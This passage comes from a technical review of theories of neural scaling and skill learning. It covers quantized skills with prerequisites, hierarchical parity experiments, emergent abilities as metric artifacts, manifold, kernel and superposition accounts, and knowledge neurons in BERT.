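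If the frequencies differ greatly and $N_0$ is zero, the network learns the skills one at a time, and each takes the same time regardless of how rare it is. The number of skills learned is then proportional to the number of training steps, and the reducible loss falls with exponent α rather than α/(α+1). For multitask sparse parity with α = 0.4, the predicted exponent is 0.4, which is closer to the measured 0.45 than the quantization model's 0.29. But this is an extreme case, and in simulations with less unequal frequencies, only the first few skills were learned one after another, while the rest had smoother, overlapping curves. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on multitask sparse parity with different settings of Adam, the best settings gave exponents between the two predictions.

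Competition changes how long skills take to learn, but the network still learns the common ones first. To show that dependence also matters, Liu and colleagues trained a small network on strings of 32 bits to give the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. The network began to improve on the third task just after it had learned to do the first two perfectly. A parity of four bits is harder than a parity of two and would come later even without dependence, so they replaced the third task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is the same size but unrelated to the other two. The network took much longer to learn this, which suggests that it had used the two smaller parities to learn the parity of bits 1 to 4.

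To represent such cases, Liu and colleagues multiply the right-hand side of the equation by a factor intended to stay near zero until the network has learned the prerequisites. In one simulation with a chain of three skills, the network learned the rarest first and the most common last, because each more common skill depended on the next rarer one. The simulation illustrates how dependence could override frequency, but Liu and colleagues had built the chain into it.

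Skills can also hinder one another. When Liu and colleagues simulated up to 100 skills in a model with only ten parameters, the model never learned some of them, and its performance on others fell below random guessing as it learned skills that were more common. Neither version of the theory allows for this, because in both a network keeps every quantum it acquires.

### Demand, complexity and prerequisites

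*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) gives a more general rule for what a network learns next. It defines the demand for a quantum, $p_q$, as the share of examples that require it. This is the quantum's use frequency, except that one example can now require several quanta, so the demands need not add up to 1. The theory can therefore handle these polygenic examples, which the original derivation left out.

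Let *I* be the set of quanta that the network already has. The conditional complexity of quantum *q* expresses how hard it is to learn from that starting point:

$$\kappa_q(I)=\frac{d_q(I)}{s_q(I)}$$

Here $d_q$ is the distance that the parameters must move before the quantum works reliably, and $s_q$ is the average strength with which examples requiring *q* push them in that direction. Only a share $p_q$ of all examples contribute to this push, so a training step with learning rate η covers a distance of about $\eta p_q s_q$. Dividing the total distance by the distance per step gives the learning time:

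$$T_q(I)\approx\frac{d_q(I)}{\eta\,p_q\,s_q(I)}\propto\frac{\kappa_q(I)}{p_q}$$

Minniti and colleagues call the inverse ratio, $p_q/\kappa_q$, the priority of the quantum. Complexity is conditional because what a network has already learned affects what it can easily learn next. Their example is computing $x^8$. This may be hard to learn directly, but a network that can already square a number only has to apply that operation three times.

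A network cannot learn some quanta until it has learned others. These prerequisites form a partial order, meaning that only some pairs of quanta have to be learned in a particular order, just as a university may require algebra before calculus but let students take history at any time. Among the quanta whose prerequisites it has learned, the network next learns the one with the highest priority.

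Suppose that quantum B depends on quantum A, while C is independent of both:

| Quantum | Demand | Conditional complexity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 4 | 1 |
| B | 3% | 1, once A is available | 3 |
| C | 2% | 1 | 2 |

By frequency, the order would be A, B, C, but under the new rule it is C, A, B. Although B has the highest priority in the table, it can only be learned after A, which is common but difficult.

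The prerequisite alone would not have changed the order. If a network needs A to carry out B, every example that requires B also requires A, so A is at least as common as B, and a ranking by demand already puts A first. The new theory gives a different order only when skills differ in complexity, or when one skill helps the network learn another without being part of it. Liu and colleagues could place the rarest skill first in their chain because they counted only how often each task appeared on its own, not how often other tasks used it.

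### From the shape of the order to a power law

The original theory assumes that the frequencies with which skills are used follow a power law. Minniti and colleagues try to explain the power law by how skills build on one another. They suggest that a few basic routines, such as recognising a noun phrase, are useful almost everywhere, while the many specialised skills built on them are each rarely needed.

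Suppose that each quantum is a prerequisite for two others, and that demand falls by a factor of 2.3 with each level. Ten levels further down, there are about 1,000 times as many quanta, and each is needed about 4,100 times less often. If one ranks all the quanta by demand, the frequency at rank *k* is roughly proportional to $k^{-1.2}$. More generally, if each quantum leads to ρ others and demand falls by a factor of β per level, then

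$$p_k\propto k^{-(1+\alpha)},\qquad 1+\alpha=\frac{\log\beta}{\log\rho}$$

and the reducible loss again falls as $n^{-\alpha}$ once the network has the first *n* quanta. In the example, α is 0.2.

The result is sensitive to the shape of the tree. With two successors per quantum, demand would have to fall by a factor of 2.12 per level, instead of 2.3, to give an exponent of 0.083, the value measured on the Pythia models. Minniti and colleagues show that the tree need not be regular, as long as the number of quanta and their demand change at rates that stay in a fixed proportion. This condition amounts to assuming the power law in another form, but it describes something researchers could in principle measure. Nobody knows the shape of the order for natural language.

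### Experiments with hierarchical parity

To test their theory, Minniti and colleagues built another parity dataset, in which the tasks form family trees. The answer to a task without a parent is the parity of a few bits. Every other task combines its parent's answer with a parity of its own using NAND, an operation that gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. They chose NAND because combining the answers by parity would produce one larger parity, in which the order of the steps doesn't matter. The network receives the bits, a label for the task and the correct answer, but no information about the trees.

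Unlike parity, NAND can be partly predicted from one input. If a network can compute neither input, the lowest possible loss is 0.81 bits. If it can compute one, the answer is determined whenever that input is 0, so the loss can fall to 0.5 bits. With both inputs, it can reach zero. The theory therefore predicts that the loss will fall in steps of known size. In one run with 32 composite tasks, Minniti and colleagues followed a task that combined its own parity with one shared by eight tasks. The network had learned the task's own parity by step 750. The loss then stayed near 0.5 bits for thousands of steps, until the network solved the task perfectly at step 11,400.

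The partial order in which a network learns tasks depends on the training data as well as on the tasks' logical structure. In an experiment with parent tasks and one generation of children, Minniti and colleagues varied how often the children appeared. When a child was 1.1 times as common as its parent, the network learned the parent first in all 96 comparisons. When the children were twice as common, the network learned 7 of them before their parents, and when they were five times as common, it learned 73 first. A parent is thus not necessarily a prerequisite, since a network can learn the child's task directly if it gets enough examples.

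In a deeper hierarchy of 60 tasks, learning time was proportional to $p^{-0.98}$, almost exactly as originally assumed, and frequency accounted for 91 per cent of the variation (on a logarithmic scale). Each additional level multiplied the time by about 1.14, but amending the prediction to include this effect raised the figure only to 93 per cent. Each level in this dataset adds only a small parity, whereas the composite task in compositional multitask sparse parity was practically unlearnable without its parts.

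Minniti and colleagues also generated datasets with three different values of α and measured how the loss fell. For each value, they found the exponent for parameters by comparing ten networks of different widths, and the exponent for data by fitting the middle part of one large network's loss curve during training.

| Intended α | Parameter exponent, measured | Data exponent, predicted | Data exponent, measured | Earlier half of the fit | Later half |
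|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.203 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | 0.259 | 0.200 | 0.253 | 0.284 | 0.153 |
| 0.34 | 0.320 | 0.253 | 0.288 | 0.434 | 0.116 |

The parameter exponents agree well with the theory's prediction that they equal α. The data exponents do not support a single power law, because the curves were much flatter in the later half of the fitted range. However, the amount of data only about doubled within each half. Minniti and colleagues fixed the frequencies when they generated the datasets, so the experiment tests whether such frequencies lead to a power law for the loss, but not whether real skills build on one another in a way that produces such frequencies.

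### Recovering units from a network that names numbers

In all these datasets, the researchers knew the components in advance. To look for unknown ones, Minniti and colleagues trained a small transformer to turn numerals into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". It had three layers and 29,196 parameters, and it learned from 300 numbers of one to six digits.

They then reconstructed its units from checkpoints, the copies of the network saved during training. For every word the transformer had to predict and every interval between checkpoints, they estimated how much the training updates in each layer had helped with that word. They did this by comparing the gradient for the word with the gradient for the whole training set. If the two point in similar directions, the update lowers the loss on that word. This produced a table for each layer, with a row for every prediction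 and a column for every interval.

Next, they searched each table for groups of predictions that had benefited at the same times. A prediction either belonged to a group or did not, and each group had a single curve showing when its members improved. They added groups one by one until the next would have explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in its layer. This produced 13 candidate quanta. Three developed almost entirely before the first saved checkpoint, and the rest mostly between steps 250 and 1,500.

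Finally, they built a smaller network around the 13 candidates, with a switch for each that determines whether it is active. They trained this reconstruction, which they call a Q-model, to reproduce the outputs of the transformer's layers at 200 checkpoints. It has about 36 per cent as many parameters as the transformer. On 300 new numbers, the two performed as follows:

| | Transformer | Q-model |
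|---|---|---|
| Single words correct, given the correct preceding words | 93.1% | 86.3% |
| Complete number names correct | 70.3% | 45.7% |

The Q-model and the transformer chose the same word in 84.7 per cent of cases, but the Q-model got far fewer complete number names right. A number name often has several words, and one wrong word makes the whole name wrong.

On new examples, the all-or-nothing groups also explained only 45 to 53 per cent of the variation in the three tables, while an unrestricted decomposition with the same number of components explained 75 to 79 per cent. About a fifth of the total effect consisted of updates that made predictions worse, which the groups could not represent. These results suggest that much of the learning did not consist of switching discrete units on, though they don't rule out such units.

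The Q-model provides limited evidence that the units build on one another. Only four connections carry information from one candidate unit to another. Deleting all four lowered accuracy on single words by 8 percentage points, and substituting matched messages lowered it by 2.5 points. These are also tests of the Q-model, so they don't show whether the transformer itself contains the same connections.

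The order of learning fit the theory. In a finer decomposition with 22 groups, the groups learned later tended to be rarer and to involve more of the network. The rank correlation between learning time and priority was about −0.77, where −1 would mean that the network always learned higher-priority groups first. But Minniti and colleagues estimated a group's complexity from how many parts of the network changed while it learned that group, without accounting for what it had already learned. The experiment therefore supports the idea that difficulty affects the order of learning, but it hardly tests whether learning one skill makes another easier.

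The candidates included no clear unit for handling zeros, and the transformer made many of its mistakes on numbers with internal zeros, such as 3002, so Minniti and colleagues supplied the missing structure themselves. They wrote a program for naming numbers, turned it into a Q-model with 20 quanta, and trained a larger transformer to match that model's intermediate results as well as the correct words. Its accuracy rose from 84.9 to 94.7 per cent on complete names, and from 61.7 to 89.0 per cent on numbers with internal zeros. A sensible division into dependent steps can evidently help a network, even if the network would not have found that division by itself.

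### Whether prerequisites make the theory easier to test

The original theory would be contradicted if a network learned a rare quantum before a common one. The amended theory can explain such a result, because the rare quantum may have been simple, or the network may not yet have learned a prerequisite for the common one. If researchers estimate complexity from learning time, no order of learning can count against the theory. Liu and colleagues had to make a similar adjustment when they modelled the unrelated parity of bits 5 to 8. Their equation matched the network's progress only after they raised the frequency assigned to that problem from 0.0045 to 0.08 partway through training, although the data had not changed.

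The scaling exponents show the same loss of precision. In the original theory, α determines both exponents, and the one for data must be smaller than the one for parameters. Liu and colleagues cite a reanalysis of DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments that gave 0.34 for parameters and 0.37 for data, which contradicts this. Minniti and colleagues allow rarer quanta to need more parameters or more examples, so that the exponents become

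$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\delta_P}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha+\delta_D}$$

where $\delta_P$ and $\delta_D$ describe how fast these needs grow with rank. The Chinchilla values now fit if α is 0.59, $\delta_P$ is 0.73 and $\delta_D$ is zero. But three adjustable numbers can reproduce many pairs of exponents, so the fit is weak evidence. In their own experiments, Minniti and colleagues set both additional terms to zero, which made the test stricter.

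The amended theory improves most on the original when researchers specify the prerequisites before training. It then predicts what will happen if they remove a prerequisite from the data or replace it with an unrelated skill of equal difficulty, which the original theory does not. In the parity experiments, the predicted effects were large. Researchers can also calculate the heights of the steps in a staircase in advance.

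Nobody has a comparable list of quanta and prerequisites for language. Liu and colleagues describe inferring one from the course of training as extremely challenging, and Minniti and colleagues have not yet applied their method to ordinary text. They cite evidence that language models learn component tasks before composite ones, but a ranking by demand predicts the same order, since every use of the composite skill also uses its components. To tell the two theories apart, researchers would have to remove standalone examples of one component from the training text while keeping the number of composite examples fixed. They would then check whether the composite skill arrives later than it does when they remove an equal amount of unrelated text.

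## The view that improvement is continuous

Both versions of the quantization model assume units that a network either has or lacks. Other researchers doubt that such units are necessary. They argue that many sudden gains come from how people score answers, and several theories derive power laws without dividing what a network learns into separate skills.

### Sudden scores from gradual progress

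Many tests use exact match, which gives a point only if every token of an answer is correct. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, show how this rule can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability $p^{10}$.

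| Probability per token (*p*) | Loss per token, in bits | Correct tokens, on average | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.32 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 9 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 90.4% |

As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model gets three more tokens right, but its score only reaches 11 per cent. Getting fewer than two more right then raises the score to 90 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens are not really independent, but the formula reproduces the shape of many published curves.

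Small tests and wide gaps between model sizes can also make a curve look sharper than it is. A model with *p* = 0.5 gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions. Researchers also tend to have few large models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so any progress between the last two shows up as a single jump.

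They gave these models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When they scored the answers by exact match, the familiar jump appeared for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula implies.

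Schaeffer and colleagues also reviewed cases of emergence that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92 per cent occurred under either exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives a point if the correct option has the highest probability. That figure is weaker evidence if most tasks use these two scores anyway. In a more direct test on Google's LaMDA models, they replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, and the jumps disappeared. They also produced jumps on purpose. Networks that compress and reconstruct images improved smoothly in average error, but appeared to acquire the ability suddenly when only images with an error below a chosen cutoff counted.

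So a jump in a score need not reflect a jump in the model. It is harder to show that *p* itself rises smoothly. Four models spread over a 500-fold range of sizes are too few to distinguish a smooth rise from several small steps. Edit distance is also averaged over digits and questions, so it could look smooth even if a network suddenly learned to get the last digit of a sum right and later suddenly learned to carry. Schaeffer and colleagues call the quantization hypothesis very interesting and accept that some emergent abilities may be genuine. Schaeffer was less cautious in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

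The same multiplication can happen with skills instead of tokens. Nam and colleagues cite a study by Okawa and colleagues in which an ability that required several skills emerged suddenly, although each skill improved smoothly. Such an ability would still be new in a practical sense. One wrong digit makes a sum wrong, so people who need correct sums may find a model useless at one size and useful at the next, even if nothing inside it changed abruptly.

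### Learning the options before the answer

A smooth loss curve can also mislead on multiple-choice tasks. Suppose a question has four options, A to D. A weak model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary and gives each of the four letters 1 per cent. A better model has learned that the next token must be one of these letters, and gives each 25 per cent. The loss on the correct letter falls from 6.6 to 2 bits, but the better model is still guessing. It can answer the question only once it moves probability from the three wrong letters to the right one.

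By then most of the fall in loss is over. A smooth curve may therefore combine gradual learning of the format with a later, more abrupt gain in knowledge. Researchers can separate the two by dividing the probability of the correct letter by the total probability of all four letters. This share stays at 25 per cent while the model learns the format. If it then jumps at some model size, the ability still emerges abruptly under a continuous metric. The Brier score avoids the problem only if researchers first rescale the probabilities in the same way.

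Multiple-choice scoring also explains less of the jumps than exact match does. A tiny change in probabilities can turn a wrong answer into a right one on a single question, but the average over a test jumps only if many questions cross that threshold at about the same model size. They might do so because they are equally difficult or because they all depend on the same skill, and we can't tell which from the scoring rule alone. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but that other discontinuities remain, for example between training runs that differ only in their random seed.

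### Approximating a smooth function

If improvement is continuous, the power laws need an explanation other than a list of skills. The simplest alternative is that a network approximates a smooth function on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw data. Photographs of a cup on a turntable contain millions of pixel values, but if only the angle changes, they lie along a one-dimensional curve. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, propose that larger networks have lower loss because they approximate the function on such a surface more finely.

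Suppose the surface has *d* dimensions and a network with *N* parameters can divide it into about *N* regions. The width of each region is then proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. Networks with the common ReLU neurons, which set negative sums to zero, compute a linear function within each region. The error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the region's width, so the squared error grows with the fourth power:

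$$L-L_\infty\propto\left(N^{-1/d}\right)^4=N^{-4/d}$$

On a two-dimensional surface, quadrupling the number of regions halves the width of each and cuts the loss to a sixteenth of its value. In 48 dimensions, the same reduction would take about 280 trillion times as many regions. The exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured on the Pythia models would correspond to a surface of about 48 dimensions. In this account, the power law comes from geometry and doesn't require a long tail of rare skills.

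Unlike the quantization model, this theory ties the exponent to the dimension of the data, which researchers can estimate separately. Sharma and Kaplan estimated it in experiments where a "student" network learned to reproduce the answers of a random "teacher" network. They varied the dimension by changing the teacher and report that the exponents agreed with the theory. They also tested the theory on image classifiers and GPT-type language models.

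In this theory the error shrinks a little everywhere as the network grows, so no group of examples should improve suddenly while the rest stay the same. Adding training examples also covers the surface more densely, which gives data the same exponent as parameters. In the quantization model, the exponent for data is α/(α+1) instead of α. When α is 0.083, however, the two predicted exponents for data are 0.083 and 0.077, and only very precise measurements could tell them apart.

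Bahri, Sharma, Kaplan and colleagues later explained that this kind of scaling applies only when the size of the network or the amount of data limits the fit. If the network is already large compared with its training set, extra width mainly averages out random variation, and the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/width, whatever the data look like.

The theory is least convincing for material as varied as text. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) gives the example of a language model that may write a sonnet, Python code or chess moves, depending on the prompt. It is not obvious why a single smooth function should cover all three.

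### Patterns learned at different speeds

Kernel theories come closer to the quantization model. A kernel is a measure of how similar two inputs are, and a kernel method predicts the answer to a new input from the answers to similar training inputs. Under certain conditions, very wide networks behave approximately like kernel methods. The function the model has to learn is a combination of eigenmodes, which are patterns over the whole range of inputs. Each eigenmode has an eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ that determines how quickly the model learns it. Broad patterns usually have large eigenvalues and fine details small ones. In 2020, Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan calculated learning curves for kernel methods and found that the model fits one mode after another as the training set grows.

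Gradient descent follows the same order. The part of mode *k* that the model has not yet learned shrinks exponentially with training time, so the squared error is

$$L(t)=\sum_k c_k^2\,e^{-2\eta\lambda_k t}$$

where $c_k^2$ is the initial error due to mode *k* and η is the learning rate. Suppose $\lambda_k$ and $c_k^2$ are both proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. By time *t*, the model has learned most of the modes up to a rank proportional to $t^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the remaining error is proportional to $t^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. If a model has room for only *n* modes, its error levels off at a value proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. These are the exponents that the quantization model gives for training steps and parameters.

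The resemblance has a mathematical basis. The solvable model of Nam and colleagues has two adjustable parameters per skill. With only one, it would be a kernel method whose eigenmodes are the skills and whose eigenvalues are their use frequencies. It would learn the skills in the same order, and the exponents would stay the same, but each skill would improve fastest at the start instead of after a plateau.

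The theories differ more in which examples should improve. Learning a quantum helps only on the examples that use it, whereas learning an eigenmode usually changes the model's answers to all inputs. If a network learns eigenmodes, the loss on a typical example should therefore fall gradually, as many modes each contribute a little. But if a dataset consists of groups with nothing in common, like the subtasks of multitask sparse parity, each mode can be confined to one group, and modes then coincide with quanta.

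Kernel theories assume that the measure of similarity stays fixed during training. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) object that language models learn new representations of grammar and meaning as they train, so a theory with fixed features explains little about how they scale with data. The same objection applies to the solvable model, whose skill functions are also fixed.

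### More room for overlapping features

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), by three of the researchers who described the domino effect, proposes a cause of scaling that doesn't depend on a data manifold or a list of skills. The three trained a small model to compress a list of up to 10,240 features, each appearing with its own frequency, into *m* numbers and then reconstruct the list. They could make the model use more or less superposition by changing weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the parameters.

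With little superposition, the model represented each of the most common features in its own direction and did not represent the rest. The loss was roughly proportional to the sum of the missing features' frequencies. The same sum appears in the quantization model. The loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did.

With strong superposition, the model represented all the features at once, in overlapping directions. An active feature then produced a small false signal for the others, and the resulting error depended on the square of the overlap. If ν directions of length 1 share *m* dimensions, the largest squared overlap between any two is at least

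$$\kappa^2=\frac{\nu-m}{m(\nu-1)}$$

For three arrows in a plane, the best arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart, with a squared overlap of 0.25. For 50,000 directions, the minimum squared overlap is about 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. When there are many more directions than dimensions, the minimum is close to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of dimensions, so doubling the width roughly halves the interference. The loss in the experiments fell roughly as 1/*m* whether the frequencies followed a power law, fell exponentially or fell in a straight line. The exponent rose above 1 only when the frequencies were very unequal, falling faster than about $k^{-1.5}$.

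If this explains how language models scale, a wider network mostly represents the same features with less interference, instead of adding features that a narrower one lacked. The exponent should also depend very little on how common the features are. Liu and colleagues tested this on four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. In the final layer, the squared overlaps between the tokens' directions fell roughly as 1/*m*. Loss fell as width increased, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, and published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

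These values are close to the predicted 1, but they don't establish the cause. Randomly chosen directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, so the overlaps show that the tokens are crowded together, not that crowding causes most of the loss. The larger models are also deeper as well as wider, and Liu and colleagues expect the processing in the layers to add its own loss, which their small model omits because it has no such layers. Tokens are also a poor stand-in for procedures, since a network could represent every word in superposition and still learn addition all at once.

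There is other evidence that power laws don't require power-law frequencies. Cagnetta and colleagues point to experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues (2026) on sequences produced by random walks on graphs, where the loss followed a power law even though the data had no explicit power-law structure.

### A dataset with a discrete and a continuous regime

Brill uses percolation theory, the study of how randomly linked points form clusters, to connect the discrete and continuous theories. In his model, the possible inputs are points on a grid, and a link joins two neighbours if the same function can handle both. If few neighbours have links, the grid consists of separate clusters, each with its own function. Above a critical share of links, a single cluster extends across the whole grid.

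At the critical point, cluster sizes follow a power law. On a grid with six or more dimensions, the size of the *k*-th largest cluster is proportional to $k^{-2}$. Brill treats the clusters as quanta and their sizes as use frequencies, which gives α = 1. Random links thus produce the power law that Michaud and colleagues had assumed. Well above the critical point, one large cluster dominates, and the task becomes approximating a single function, as in the theory of Sharma and Kaplan.

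Even when clusters are separate, a network need not learn each one all at once, because each cluster is itself a small manifold. At the critical point this manifold has four dimensions, and the error on it falls as $n_k^{-c/4}$, where $n_k$ is the capacity that the network devotes to the cluster and *c* depends on the method of approximation. A growing network keeps refining its fit to the largest clusters while it starts on smaller ones. If *c*/4 is much larger than α, the network fits each cluster quickly, and the loss depends on how many clusters it has learned. If *c*/4 is much smaller than α, the loss depends on the slow refinement of the large clusters. For ReLU networks *c* is typically 4, so *c*/4 and α are both 1 and the network lies on the boundary between these two cases.

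In Brill's model, skills can be separate in the data while a network learns each of them gradually. The model is a useful counterexample to the assumption that distinct units must be either present or absent, but it is much weaker as an account of language. Brill assumes that the links are random, and an exponent of 1 is far above the values of around 0.1 that are common in practice. He leaves open how to convert the capacity in his formulas into a number of parameters, and he tested the theory on simulated clusters instead of text.

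### Exponents from the statistics of text

All these theories contain quantities that are hard to measure in language, such as the dimension of a manifold or the frequency of a quantum. Cagnetta and colleagues start from two properties of the text itself. The first is how much each additional token of context helps predict the next one. Given the previous *n* tokens, the uncertainty about the next token exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to $n^{-\gamma}$. The second is how fast the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with distance. They model its strength at *n* tokens apart as proportional to $n^{-\beta}$.

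A model can learn to use a connection only if it stands out from chance. In a training set of *P* tokens, random fluctuations in the counts are proportional to $P^{-1/2}$. Setting the strength of the connection equal to this noise gives the longest distance that the model can use:

$$n^*\propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

If the model quickly learns to make good use of all the context within this distance, the remaining loss comes mainly from the context beyond it. Substituting *n*\* into the first relation gives

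$$L-L_\infty\propto (n^*)^{-\gamma}\propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained GPT-2-style models on different amounts of each, and LLaMA-style ones on TinyStories.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent for data | Extra data needed to double the usable context |
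|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 3.4-fold |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 3.7-fold |

The measured loss curves matched the predictions within the margins of error over most of the range, though those margins are fairly wide for WikiText (the predicted exponent is 0.141 ± 0.025). The theory also predicts how the loss changes when a model sees only a given number of preceding tokens. After rescaling by powers of *n* calculated from γ and β, the curves for different context lengths approximately coincided. Predicting this overlap is a more demanding test of the theory than matching a single slope.

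The prediction has no parameters fitted to the scaling curve, but it depends partly on trained networks. Counting every context is impractical, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of the models they had trained on the most data. Different architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. But the usable context in the experiments was only a few tens of tokens, and nobody knows whether the same relation holds for models trained on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

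The theory explains the average loss without invoking skills, but it still has thresholds. Connections over a distance *n* become usable only once the training set has about $n^{2\beta}$ tokens, up to a constant factor. The quantization model also has a threshold, the τ examples that a network needs to learn a quantum. The order of learning depends on distance within the text in this theory, but on frequency of use in the quantization model. Researchers could test the two theories by comparing common abilities that depend on distant words with rare ones that need only the last few words. If distance determines the order, the rare abilities should appear first.

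## The view that a skill or fact sits in a few neurons

The theories so far concern how a network's loss falls as it learns, while the localist view, that a fact or skill sits in a few neurons, is about the finished network. Most work on this view examines the feed-forward layers. In 2020, Geva and colleagues compared these layers to a memory of keys and values. A neuron's incoming weights are the key and determine which inputs activate it. Its outgoing weights are the value, a list of numbers that the neuron adds to the model's intermediate state in proportion to its activation. This makes some words more likely and others less likely. For example, a neuron that activates when a text mentions both Ireland and a capital could raise the probability of "Dublin".

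### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, turned this idea into a search method. They use "knowledge neuron" for a neuron whose activation they credit with the recall of a particular fact. They looked for such neurons in BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks in a text instead of continuing it. The version they used has 12 feed-forward layers with 3,072 neurons each. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Ireland, capital and Dublin. The model has to fill the blank in a prompt like "The capital of Ireland is __".

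For a prompt *x*, let $P_x(w)$ be the probability of the correct answer when neuron *i* has activation *w* and the rest of the network computes as usual. If $\bar w_i$ is the neuron's normal activation on this prompt, its attribution score is

$$\text{Attr}(w_i)=\bar w_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial P_x(\alpha\bar w_i)}{\partial w_i}\,d\alpha$$

The formula raises the neuron from zero to its normal activation and adds up the resulting small changes in probability. This technique, called integrated gradients, is used because the ordinary gradient can be close to zero at the normal activation if the probability has levelled off. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. Because only one neuron varies, the exact integral equals $P_x(\bar w_i)-P_x(0)$, the probability lost when that neuron alone is off. If the probability of "Dublin" is 0.60 normally and 0.50 without the neuron, the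 score is 0.10.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least 20 per cent of the highest score. Some of these might respond to the wording of the prompt instead of the fact. To filter them out, they phrased each fact in about nine ways on average and kept only neurons that passed the first test on more than 70 per cent of the fact's prompts. They then adjusted the 70 per cent threshold for each relation until its facts had between two and five neurons on average, so they chose the small number of neurons per fact themselves.

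Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the upper layers. Two facts shared 1.23 neurons on average if they were about the same relation and 0.09 if they were about different relations. When the researchers instead picked the most active neurons, the averages for shared neurons were 2.85 and 1.92, so the attribution score finds more specific neurons.

Rephrasing a prompt doesn't change its subject, so a neuron that responds to any mention of Ireland could pass the filter. Dai and colleagues checked for this using sentences from the web, hiding the answer from the model wherever it appeared. The knowledge neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences with both the subject and the answer, and 0.019 on sentences with the subject but not the answer. In the Irish example, the neurons were most active on sentences that describe Dublin as the capital and hardly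 active on sentences about visiting the city.

### Suppressing, amplifying and rewriting a fact

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Making either change to the most active neurons lowered it by about 1 per cent. The suppression result is partly to be expected, since the attribution score used to select the neurons already measures how much probability is lost when a neuron is off. Doubling is a fairer test because the selection did not involve activations above the normal level.

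These changes are relative. A 29 per cent fall lowers a probability of 0.60 to 0.43, and the correct answer may well remain the most likely one. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) consider this a serious weakness in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in only 1.66 to 47.86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

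Dai and colleagues had similar results when they tried to replace facts. They changed the outgoing weights of about four neurons by subtracting the vector that represents the old answer and adding eight times the vector for the new one. The model gave a different answer in 48.5 per cent of cases and the intended one in 34.4 per cent. With random neurons, the figures were 4.7 and 0 per cent. Equally active neurons would have been a stricter comparison than random ones, because a neuron with an activation near zero has almost no influence whatever its outgoing weights are.

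Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations. For each of four relations, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts and set their outgoing weights to zero. They report the effect as perplexity, which doubles whenever the average loss rises by 1 bit. Converted to bits, the loss increased as follows:

| Erased relation | Increase on that relation | Increase on other relations |
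|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1.05 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Citizenship | 0.45 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Occupation | 1.19 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Place of work | 1.27 bits | 0.14 bits |

The damage was far greater on the intended relation, which is the study's best evidence that these neurons are specific. It is less clear that the edit erased knowledge, because the model had little knowledge of birthplaces to begin with. Its perplexity for place of birth was 1,450 before the edit, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,450 equally likely words.

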